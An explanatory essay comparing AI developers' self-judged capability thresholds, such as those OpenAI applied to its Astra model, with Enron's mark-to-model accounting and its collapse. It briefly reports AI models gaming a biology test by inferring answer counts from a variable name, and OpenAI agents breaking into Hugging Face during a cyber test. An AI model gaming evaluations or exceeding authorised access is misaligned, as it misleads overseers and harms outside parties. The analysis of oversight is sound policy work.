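# Self-assessed risk thresholds in frontier AI and the lessons of mark-to-model accounting

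## What risk thresholds and model-based valuations are

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish policies that name dangerous abilities a model might acquire and say what the company will do if a model acquires one. Each company decides for itself whether a given model has such an ability. Accounting has long had a similar arrangement. A firm that owns something with no market price, such as a 20-year contract to deliver gas, still has to value it, often using a formula it chose and assumptions it supplied. Enron, which became one of the largest energy traders in the United States, used this method widely. It went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years.

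The word "model" means different things in AI and accounting. An AI model is a trained system, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A valuation model is a calculation that turns assumptions about the future into a price today.

### How a developer judges a threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a published policy that states which dangers the company tests for and what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, put forward the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published its first version that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such a policy. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but lawmakers have since built on them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, counts them among the foundations of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE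 Act and the EU AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept its own framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

A safety framework centres on its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or further review. A threshold judgement is the decision about whether a given model has crossed one.

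Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of AI capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. Each has a High threshold and a Critical threshold above it. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently" reduced the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

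A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, with no human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when someone gives it only a broad goal. OpenAI attaches no number to "many". This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI still applied it in September 2026, though it may not last. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was in preparation. (The breach took place in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.)

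Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more quantitative. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise predict, and at double the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend looks likely to speed up further.

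Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, their effective scale grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold in a year (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, and Anthropic warns against confusing the two.

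Anthropic rewrote this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them, but overall progress stays level because something else is slowing it down. Anthropic also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning it is hard to turn into something measurable.

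Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines these as levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections. In version 3.0, from September 2025, the level for cyberattacks covers a model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, the company updated its account of the framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) to add another type of threshold, tracked capability levels, in certain domains.

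Once the developer has a definition, it picks tests and runs them. OpenAI, for example, published many of the steps it took with Astra, the model it released on September 3, 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. One of its tests was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives the flawed code and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an attack. It earns partial credit for each stage and full credit once it can make the engine run any code the model chooses. Astra scored 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

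Staff then have to decide what a score means. OpenAI doubted its own result because the flaws were public, so Astra might have learned about them in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was being tested on and broke in using a different one it recalled from the published record. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

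The company's experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it escaped the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. Irregular, an outside security company, also ran tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

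OpenAI had to choose the thresholds for its biology tests. One test uses unpublished laboratory measurements of SHP2, a well-studied human protein. The model is shown the effects of about half of a set of mutations on the protein's activity and predicts the effects of the rest. OpenAI scores the predictions by R², a statistic that equals 1 when they match the measurements exactly. It set an "indicative threshold" of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but called the figure preliminary and admitted that setting it was difficult. Astra's best score was 0.40, and it also fell below the thresholds on the other three current tests for Critical biological ability. OpenAI regards a low score on the SHP2 test as a possible sign that a model's Critical abilities are limited, so the choice of 0.60 matters, because Astra would have exceeded a threshold of 0.35.

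The developer also decides when a test has stopped being useful. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because some versions of the model under development had used a variable name in the test software to infer how many correct answers each question had.

Outside evaluators take part in some of this. They test a model or review a developer's reasoning, whether or not they have the duties of an auditor. Irregular is one, and so is SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. SecureBio tested Astra before its release and recorded its highest scores to date on several biology tests.

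Even with all the test results available, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the company's research threshold. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Executives make the final decision. According to OpenAI's account of its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on abilities and safeguards and advises on whether a model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, staff draft the assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Google DeepMind describes a process that ends in "explicit determinations of risk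 acceptability". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, finds that the process still rests on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, and its framework required it to do more than it would have for a lower rating. The company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added monitoring that can halt the model in the middle of a task. It also initially limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

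The last step is publication. Developers publish a system card with a model to report its tests and safeguards. OpenAI released Astra's system card on the same day as the model and amended it several times that month, once to correct health scores that a faulty setup had distorted. Anthropic also publishes system cards, and every three to six months it adds a Risk Report, which assesses the catastrophic risks of all its models in scope and includes the company's view on whether it has crossed its thresholds.

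### How a firm values an asset that has no price

Accountants can value an asset in more than one way. Under historical cost, a firm records what it paid and later subtracts for wear or lasting loss of value. An office block that cost $5 million in 1990 never rises above $5 million in the books, even if neighbouring blocks have sold for $20 million. This figure is easy to check against the receipt, but it can be badly out of date.

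Fair value is the price an asset would sell for in an orderly sale on the reporting date, which excludes a forced sale by an owner who urgently needs cash. When the asset trades on a market, the firm can mark it to market, which means recording it at its current market price and booking the change as profit or loss. If a firm buys 1,000 shares at $50 and they trade at $60 at the end of the quarter, it books a profit of $10,000 even though it has sold nothing. Anyone can check the valuation by looking up the share price.

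A long-term supply contract or a stake in a private company often has no such price. The firm can then mark the asset to model, which means recording it at a value that a model computes. Typically, the firm forecasts the cash the asset will bring in each year and converts it into today's money.

The US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules for American companies, sorted fair values into three levels in 2006, and the international rules use the same scheme. Level 1 is for assets with identical counterparts that trade in an active market, such as listed shares. At Level 2, the firm uses other market data. For example, it can value a bond that seldom trades from the yields on similar bonds that trade more often. Level 3 is for assets whose value depends significantly on unobservable inputs, which are assumptions that no market data can confirm, such as the price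 of electricity 15 years from now. A single unobservable input puts the whole asset in Level 3 if it matters enough to the result, however solid the other data are.

Take a firm that signs a 20-year contract and expects to earn $10 million a year from it. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because the firm could have invested it in the meantime and because it may never arrive. The firm allows for this with a discount rate, here 8% a year. The $10 million due in one year is worth 10 ÷ 1.08, or $9.3 million, today. The $10 million due in year 20 is worth 10 ÷ 1.08²⁰, or only $2.1 million. The value of the contract is the sum of all 20 terms:

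10/1.08 + 10/1.08² + … + 10/1.08²⁰ = 98.2

So the contract is worth $98.2 million today. If the firm paid nothing for it, and the accounting rules allow it to mark the contract to model, it can book $98.2 million as profit on the day it signs. Under the older method, it would book $10 million each year as it earned the money. If the forecast holds, both methods reach the same total of $200 million over 20 years, but marking to model books nearly half of that on the first day.

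Now suppose that someone at the firm raises the forecast. Earnings in years 1 to 5 stay at $10 million, but for years 6 to 20 the firm assumes $12 million. The extra $2 million a year, discounted at 8%, adds $11.7 million to the value of the contract, and the firm books that as profit at once. The contract is the same and no cash has come in. The new number may be perfectly sincere, but nobody can check it, since no market quotes a price for those years. (Changing the discount rate has a similar effect: a cut from 8% to 7% in the original example adds $7.8 million.)

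A mistake comes to light eventually. If the firm accepts at the end of year 5 that earnings will stay at $10 million, it has to write off $17.1 million, more than it gained, because the missing money is now five years closer. Comparing past estimates with what later happened is called back-testing, and for this contract the first useful comparison is five years away. Until then the main outside check is the auditor, which gives a formal opinion on the firm's statements under set standards. An auditor can test the arithmetic and ask for the reasons behind the $12 million, but it has no way to look up whether that figure is right.

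### How the parts correspond

A developer usually benefits from finding that its model has not crossed a threshold, just as a firm usually benefits from finding that an asset is worth more.

| | Threshold judgement | Mark-to-model valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule? | The developer, in its safety framework | A standard setter, such as the Financial Accounting Standards Board |
| Who picks the model? | The developer picks the tests and sets the pass marks | The firm picks the valuation model |
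| Who supplies the inputs? | The developer's staff, with some results from evaluators | The firm's staff, from market data where it exists and from their own forecasts where it does not |
| Who gains from a favourable answer? | The developer, which can release sooner and with fewer safeguards | The firm, which reports a higher profit, and managers whose pay depends on it |
| Who checks? | The developer's executives and board, and evaluators it works with | The firm's board, and an auditor that the firm pays |

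## How Enron valued its own contracts and investments

In 1991 Enron was a gas pipeline company with a new trading unit, Enron Gas Services, which bought and sold natural gas under contracts that could run for years. Jeffrey Skilling, a former McKinsey consultant, ran the unit. He wanted Enron to book the whole expected profit from a contract on the day it signed, like the firm with the $98.2 million contract above.

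### The SEC's letter

On June 11, 1991, Enron told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of listed companies, that it intended to mark the unit's gas contracts to market. Few companies outside finance did so at the time. Enron argued that trading gas for future delivery was like trading securities, and enclosed letters of support from its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and another large accounting firm, Ernst & Young.

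The SEC's staff had doubts, and over the following months they exchanged at least eight letters with Enron and met its representatives twice. At one point they suggested that Enron keep its traditional accounts and publish the mark-to-market results alongside them until the staff had a better idea of how reliable the new figures were. Enron resisted, writing that it would calculate earnings from "known spreads and balanced positions", with little room for subjective judgement. This claim was fair for balanced positions, in which a trader has agreed to buy as much gas as it has agreed to sell. The trader's profit is then the spread between two prices already fixed in its contracts, so calculating it requires no forecast.

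The staff also remembered the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when American lenders' losses stayed hidden because they kept investments on their books at the original cost long after the investments had lost much of their value. The timing helped Enron too, according to *Fair value in financial reporting* (Gwilliam and Jackson, 2007), because Walter Schuetze, a passionate supporter of fair value, became the SEC's chief accountant in January 1992. On January 30 he wrote that the SEC would not object. His letter noted Enron's assurances that it would use market prices where they existed, and otherwise a model based on objective data such as actual bids and offers.

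The SEC's letter allowed Enron to make the change starting in the first quarter of 1992. Twelve days later Enron replied that it would apply the method to 1991 instead, and that the effect on that year's earnings was not material. The SEC apparently did not answer. In 2002 the newsletter Natural Gas Week quoted former employees who disputed Enron's account to the SEC, saying that Enron had signed two large supply contracts in the second half of 1991 and used the new method to lift its results for those two quarters.

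Income at Enron's gas unit doubled in 1992. According to *Expanding Gas Marketing*, a chapter of a company history, income was $147 million that year and $169 million the next, but part of that income was profit that Enron only expected to make.

### From traded gas to assets without a price

The SEC had agreed to mark-to-market accounting for Enron's natural gas trades. Enron extended the method to electricity, coal, and paper and pulp, and later to investments in other companies, apparently without asking the SEC again. By the end of 2000 it used the method for $22.8 billion of its $65.5 billion in assets, or about 35%. Most of these assets were trading contracts, which were offset by $19.9 billion of liabilities valued the same way. Accounting rules generally required the method for energy trading from 1998, when Enron was already using it.

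Enron had a weaker case for marking to market its merchant investments, which were stakes in start-ups and energy businesses that it planned to sell later. It reasoned that venture capital funds are allowed to mark their holdings to market and that it was doing much the same thing. Neal Batson, the court-appointed examiner in Enron's bankruptcy, called this stance "aggressive".

As Enron applied the method more widely, it had less evidence for its valuations. It could value a short, standard gas contract from prices on the New York Mercantile Exchange. But its retail unit, Enron Energy Services, signed long, complicated contracts to supply and manage energy for large commercial customers. To value those, staff had to guess gas prices many years ahead, interest rates, and how fast governments would deregulate the energy business.

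In February 2001, for example, Enron announced a 15-year agreement to manage energy for Eli Lilly. KPMG Consulting valued Enron's interest at $39.7 million by estimating the energy savings and discounting them at 8.25% and 8.5%, about what a reasonably sound company would pay to borrow. Batson objected that such a rate covers the risk that a borrower will not pay, but not the risk that the savings never appear. Enron transferred the interest to a financing vehicle for $38 million. Its retail segment reported $40 million of income before interest and tax that quarter, nearly all of it from this one estimate.

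Enron also booked $65 million in the second half of 1999 from a contract to supply gas to an unfinished power station at Cuiabá in Brazil, through a pipeline that was also unfinished. Enron owned 65% of the station, so it was in effect on both sides of the deal.

Unrealized gains of this kind made up a little more than half of Enron's reported pretax earnings in 2000, up from a third in 1999, according to the magazine CFO, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

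### The Blockbuster contract

In April 2000 Enron's broadband unit agreed with Blockbuster, the largest American video rental chain, to send films to people's homes over a telecommunications network, with Blockbuster obtaining the rights to the films. In July Enron announced this as a 20-year exclusive deal. Enron did not yet have the technology to deliver films commercially. Blockbuster did not have the rights to distribute new films online and warned that getting them could take years.

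By late summer the broadband unit expected to miss its earnings target. According to the SEC's *Complaint* against two of the unit's executives, one of them asked a finance specialist whether Enron could record any profit from the Blockbuster contract before the end of the year. To do this, Enron put the contract into a joint venture and sold part of the venture to an outside vehicle financed by a bank. Enron could then record the sale price as profit immediately.

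Andersen valued the contract at between $120 million and $150 million. It assumed a number of customers, worked out the cash they would bring in, and discounted it at 31% to 34% a year. Rates this high shrink a forecast sharply (at 33%, $10 million due in ten years is worth less than $0.6 million today), but there was no business yet on which to base the forecast. Enron sold 45% of its interest for $57 million, which implies about $127 million for the whole interest. It booked $53 million of profit in the fourth quarter of 2000, out of the broadband unit's total earnings of $63 million for that quarter.

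Through a side contract called a total return swap, Enron kept the right to all future proceeds from what it had sold. The SEC also alleged that Enron's chief financial officer had assured the bank that it would not lose money, and that Enron had promised its joint-venture partner its investment back within months, plus a fixed profit. If so, no outsider had risked anything on the valuation, and the $57 million was more like a loan than a sale price.

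On March 9, 2001, Enron and Blockbuster ended the agreement. Instead of writing off the venture, as would have been natural, Enron announced that it would talk to other companies about delivering films, games and music. It raised the value of the swap by $58 million and sold the increase in the same way. No contracts followed, and by late summer Enron had decided to close the business. It had reported a total of $111 million in profit on the venture over two successive quarters, but the venture proved worthless.

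Batson questioned whether a public company should record the result of Andersen's analysis as income, though he accepted that a venture capitalist might find the analysis useful when deciding whether to put seed money into a speculative start-up.

### Mariner Energy

Enron used its own model to value its stake in Mariner Energy, a private oil and gas company. The SEC's *First Amended Complaint* against Skilling and Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer, alleged that Causey and others directed Enron staff to raise Mariner's value by $100 million in the fourth quarter of 2000 to help close the gap between Enron's results and its target. That was also the quarter of the first Blockbuster sale. Enron reported net income of $979 million for the whole year.

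Enron could change the Mariner valuation just by changing the model, without a joint venture, bank or swap. Even a small change to a model can have a large effect. For example, if an oil company expects to pump 5 million barrels a year for ten years, raising the assumed price by $3 a barrel adds $15 million a year. At a discount rate of 8%, that is worth about $101 million today.

Former employees of other Enron units told reporters of similar habits. A former manager in the wholesale trading business said staff there set their estimates of future prices too high and then raised them further, often at the end of a quarter. Former employees of the retail unit said staff there routinely assumed energy prices that were too low for the later years of a contract. Both errors raised reported profit. A sincere mistake about the energy market would have pushed both units' estimates in the same direction.

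### How pay rewarded high estimates

According to former employee Margaret Ceconi, bonuses in the retail unit depended on the full marked value of the deals staff completed. A more optimistic forecast for a contract's later years therefore raised an employee's bonus as well as Enron's reported profit. The employee received the bonus long before anyone could compare the forecast with actual earnings, and might have left by then.

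Senior executives gained mainly through the share price. According to the SEC, Skilling received about $200 million from selling Enron stock between 1998 and 2001, and more than $14 million in salary and bonuses.

Because the method records nearly all of a contract's profit in the first year, the contract adds little to earnings in the second. A firm that wants to report growth therefore has to sign more or bigger contracts each year, or value them more generously. Forbes warned of this as early as May 1993. According to the SEC, Skilling and Causey wanted reported earnings to grow smoothly by 15% to 20% a year.

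### The Raptors

Marking to market also means booking losses when values fall, and many of Enron's technology investments began to lose value in 2000. Enron had already found a way to avoid booking losses on its stake in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider whose shares it bought for $10 million in March 1998. Rhythms went public in April 1999, and by June Enron's stake was worth $260 million. That value came from the public share price, not a model. But Enron had booked the gain and could not sell before November, so it would have to book a loss if the price fell.

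Enron therefore arranged a hedge, a contract that would pay out if its Rhythms shares fell. The other party was LJM, a partnership run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, and Enron gave LJM Enron stock in return. Enron cancelled the arrangement in 2000 and sold its Rhythms shares for about $50 million, a large gain on what it had paid but far less than a real hedge would have secured.

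Enron then repeated the idea with four vehicles called the Raptors. Under the accounting rules of the time, a company could keep a vehicle off its books if an independent investor controlled it and contributed at least 3% of its capital, with that money truly at risk. Fastow's second partnership, LJM2, put $30 million into the first Raptor. Enron backed the Raptors with its own shares, and they promised to pay Enron if certain Enron investments lost value. When an investment fell, Enron booked the loss together with an equal gain on the Raptor's promise, so its reported profit did not change.

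Suppose an investment falls from $100 million to $40 million, so the Raptor owes Enron $60 million. If the Raptor holds $100 million of Enron shares, it can pay, but Enron is then covering the loss with its own shares and no outside party bears any of it. If Enron's share price also halves, the Raptor's shares are worth only $50 million and it cannot pay in full. In 2001 the investments and Enron's shares fell together.

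The SEC alleged that even the $30 million was never at risk. It said Causey and Fastow had privately agreed that LJM2 would get back its money, plus $11 million, before any hedging began. Enron then paid $41 million for an option on its own stock, a purchase that had no business purpose, according to the SEC. In return, Fastow let Enron's employees choose the values at which the investments entered the hedge. The SEC said the employees backdated the hedge on shares in a company called Avici to capture the stock's highest price ever, though they knew the price had since fallen.

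Enron's board later commissioned an inquiry led by one of its directors. *Report of the Special Investigation Committee* (Powers, 2002) found that the Raptors had allowed Enron to avoid showing almost $1 billion of losses in just over a year. The committee also found that many major transactions "apparently were designed to achieve favorable financial statement results" (quoted in CNN Money, *Enron scathed in report*, 2002). Fastow made $30 million from the partnerships.

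### Why internal control failed

Enron's Risk Assessment and Control department reviewed proposed deals. The board also told the department's head, the chief risk officer, to review every transaction with Fastow's partnerships. Powers found that the officer interpreted this task more narrowly than the directors had reason to believe, and did not make sure that anyone carefully checked the terms.

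Even a more diligent reviewer would have faced pressure from the top. The SEC alleged that Skilling and Causey set each unit's targets by working back from what Wall Street analysts expected, whether or not the business could earn that much. When results fell short, executives filled what staff called the "gap" or the "stretch" with accounting adjustments. Skilling supervised both the unit heads and the senior finance and accounting managers, so an employee who challenged a valuation was in effect challenging the chief executive's target. In Enron's deals with the partnerships, its chief financial officer was also the counterparty.

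The directors were no better placed to catch a wrong number. The board and its committees met about five times a year and spent less than an hour on even the most complicated transactions, even though Andersen had warned them of "high-risk accounting". Batson concluded that Skilling and the chairman, Kenneth Lay, had breached their duty to supervise several of the vehicles, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Enron Examiner Says Lay Is Liable*.

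### The charges of autumn 2001

Skilling resigned on August 14, 2001, a year after Enron's shares peaked at $90. In October the company reported a quarterly loss of $618 million, after taking a pre-tax charge of $710 million for the failed hedges. It also cut shareholders' equity by $1 billion, because it had issued shares in exchange for a promise of payment and recorded the promise as an asset. Accounting rules treat such a promise as a deduction from equity until the money arrives.

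In November Enron conceded that nobody should rely on its financial statements since 1997, and cut its reported profits for those years by nearly $600 million, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*. About $500 million of the cut came from including two vehicles and a related partnership that should have been on Enron's books all along, so most of the restatement did not come from revaluing long-term contracts. Trading partners demanded more cash as security, a rescue merger with its rival Dynegy fell through, and Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2.

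### Error, bias and fraud

An honest error is a forecast made in good faith that turns out wrong, and Enron surely made some. Gwilliam and Jackson note that a valuation is one figure representing a range of possible outcomes, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove that the figure was unreasonable at the time. Over many contracts, though, honest errors should include both overvaluations and undervaluations.

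Errors are biased when they mostly go one way. Enron's accounting for JEDI is a clear example. JEDI was an investment partnership that Enron half owned and that held 12 million Enron shares. When the shares rose in the first quarter of 2000, Enron booked $126 million as its part of the gain, although companies may not normally count a rise in their own stock as income. A year later the shares had fallen, and the same treatment would have produced a $90 million loss. Enron left the loss out, apparently on Andersen's advice, on the grounds that it had decided to stop recording gains. The shares had a market price throughout, so a mistaken forecast cannot explain the difference.

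The SEC alleged that by early 2001 Enron had overvalued its retail contracts by hundreds of millions of dollars. Together with bills that Californian utilities had not paid and a new regulatory surcharge, this left the retail unit facing losses approaching $1 billion. Enron moved the contracts into its much larger wholesale division, whose trading profits could absorb the losses, and reported a small profit for the retail unit. After the bankruptcy, it got court permission to abandon 700 of the contracts as burdensome.

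Fraud requires someone to know that a figure is false or to hide a fact that would change it. Enron's secret promises to Fastow's partnerships and to the banks fit this description, but fraud does not require a related party. If the SEC was right about Mariner, Enron's staff committed fraud there using only a model. An inflated value looks the same whether the person who entered it was hopeful or lying, so investigators had to rely on evidence such as emails, budget gaps and colleagues' testimony. In May 2006 a jury convicted Skilling on 19 counts, including securities fraud and false statements to auditors, according to the law blog Securities Lawyer 101.

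When Batson recalculated Enron's 2000 accounts without the transactions he thought the company had treated wrongly, almost all of the profit disappeared.

| Enron's net income for 2000 | $ million |
|---|---|
| As reported | 979 |
| "Sales" of assets to vehicles, with Enron keeping the risk | −352 |
| Hedges without economic substance | −346 |
| Tax transactions | −269 |
| Trusts that belonged on Enron's books | +30 |
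| As recalculated | 42 |

He also revised Enron's debt up from $10.2 billion to $22.1 billion. About $4 billion of the increase came from prepays, which were bank loans that Enron presented as sales of gas, oil or electricity for later delivery. Enron needed them because marked-up contracts produced profit but no cash, and analysts would have noticed the difference. Between 1992 and 2001, Enron borrowed at least $8.6 billion through prepays.

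Related-party deals explain most of what Enron admitted in the autumn of 2001, and the immediate loss of trust. Enron needed those deals largely because its generous valuations had left it with gains to defend and profits to match with borrowed cash. Its troubles also came from the large sums it had put into foreign power projects and other ventures that failed as businesses. One analyst told Congress that $10 billion to $15 billion of its real assets, about a third, were "mostly dead in the water".

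Writers on Enron disagree about how much blame the accounting method deserves. Batson thought that mark-to-market accounting, properly used, arguably gave investors better information than historical cost, and he blamed the financial engineering around it. The review article *TRACKS* takes a similar view, finding that Enron misused historical cost as well as fair value and rejecting the argument that marking to model should be delayed until conditions improve. The Cato Institute argues that managers set out to mislead, and that detailed accounting rules helped them by teaching people to check for compliance and little else. *The Fall of Enron* (Healy and Palepu, 2003) focuses instead on the capital market intermediaries, whose own incentives interfered with their job of protecting investors.

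On the other side, Benston (2006), in *Fair-value accounting*, put much of the blame on the misuse of fair value. Gwilliam and Jackson reply to Batson that knowing the theory was sound and only the practice failed doesn't help an investor who has a misleading profit figure. They expect the same problems wherever managers need a number and can pay someone to support it.

Batson's table does not show whether Enron valued its contracts and investments properly, because he hired no valuation experts and did not test the valuations. Even the $42 million of profit that remained after his adjustments therefore rests partly on Enron's own estimates. Another analyst, Haldeman, argued in 2006 that the trading contracts must have been overvalued too, because far fewer assets turned up in the bankruptcy than the 2000 accounts had shown. But Haldeman gave no specific examples, and changes in energy prices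 and the collapse itself could also have reduced the assets.

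## The view that developers should judge their own models

Companies that judge their own models seldom argue that they should always do so. Anthropic wrote in version 3.4 of its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which arguments are good enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned on November 30, 2026, against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Serious defenders of self-assessment make the narrower claim that the developer is the best judge available for now, provided it publishes its reasoning.

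### The developer's case

A developer knows how it trained a model, where its tests went wrong and what its own staff use the model for, and much of the evidence about the model's risks is of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 uses eight main claims to argue that misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend, is unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Parts of the argument concern how Anthropic trained the models and how it monitors them inside the company, and someone who could only question the finished models would be unable to check those parts.

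Speed is another argument for letting developers judge their own models. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to learn more about biological risk, but found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. In 2024 it also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. An outside body with a formal approval process would probably be slower still. But developers can also test too hastily. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month testing schedule, which pushed teams to run tests often instead of improving them, so the company moved to six months.

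Developers also hold evidence that they do not want to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they hardly justify withholding the evidence from an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential. Anthropic drew the same conclusion in October 2026, when it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access.

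It is also unclear who else could do the job. Financial auditors have professional exams, detailed standards and a long record of past cases. Anthropic notes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing a Risk Report, and calls its own attempts "an experiment". It adds that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. If so, the verdict could depend heavily on which outside reviewer the company asked.

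The last argument is about reputation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that behaves responsibly attracts staff and customers and so pushes its rivals to copy it. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and writes that after a few such conversations those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Publishing a detailed risk analysis puts this reputation at stake, because readers can find the mistakes. Anthropic (2026) accepts, in a Public Benefit Report it plans to issue every year, that it owes the public "an honest accounting" and does not expect anyone to take its progress on faith.

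Reputation deters a developer from judging its own model too leniently only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Suppose an early release is worth $1 billion, and getting caught would cost the developer $20 billion in lost customers and staff. Leniency is then profitable on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 5%. Redactions lower that chance, so defending self-assessment on grounds of secrecy weakens the case that reputation keeps developers honest.

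A reputation for keeping promises also depends on not changing them. Before February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced this with plans for the company and separate recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the change broke promises people had relied on in making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic design principle is flexibility. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would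 not follow in practice. It also pointed out that the new Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

### The parallel defence of fair value

Defenders of fair value similarly argue that the managers who negotiated a 20-year contract know more about it than any investor does. Investors can learn some of what those managers know from an estimate in the accounts, but not from a record of the original cost.

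Historical cost accounting also allows manipulation, because the firm chooses when to sell. Suppose a firm bought two buildings for $5 million each, and one is now worth $8 million and the other $2 million. Together they are still worth the $10 million the firm paid. If the firm sells the first, it reports a profit of $3 million, and it can keep the second on its books at $5 million for as long as it can argue that the fall is temporary. Under fair value accounting, the gain and the loss cancel out whichever building it sells.

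After 2008, many critics blamed fair value accounting for deepening the financial crisis. In the spiral they described, a bank marks its mortgage securities down to a depressed market price, which reduces its capital below what regulators require. The bank sells securities to repair the shortfall, the price drops again, and every other bank that holds them has to record a loss too.

*Did Fair-Value Accounting Contribute to the Financial Crisis?* (Laux and Leuz, 2010) found little evidence that fair-value accounting forced excessive losses on banks on a large scale. Fair values had a limited effect on most banks' profits and regulatory capital, partly because banks kept most of their loans at cost. The rules also let banks use models when the only market prices came from distressed sales. This supports the case for marking to model, since a bank that can use its own estimate need not book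 a loss whenever a distressed sale lowers the market price. But Laux and Leuz also found signs that banks had overvalued their assets during the crisis, so their findings give no assurance that the banks' own estimates were accurate.

### Who decides at Anthropic

The most complete example of self-assessment in AI is version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2.

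Staff experts at Anthropic assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing and releasing models. After deciding, they send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the board.

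The board and the Trust have to approve the report themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report, or any section of one, and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It has less say over the policy itself, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

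At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report. Other staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the complete report, but Anthropic decided that some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. In the public version, Anthropic must acknowledge each redaction and aims to give a brief reason for it.

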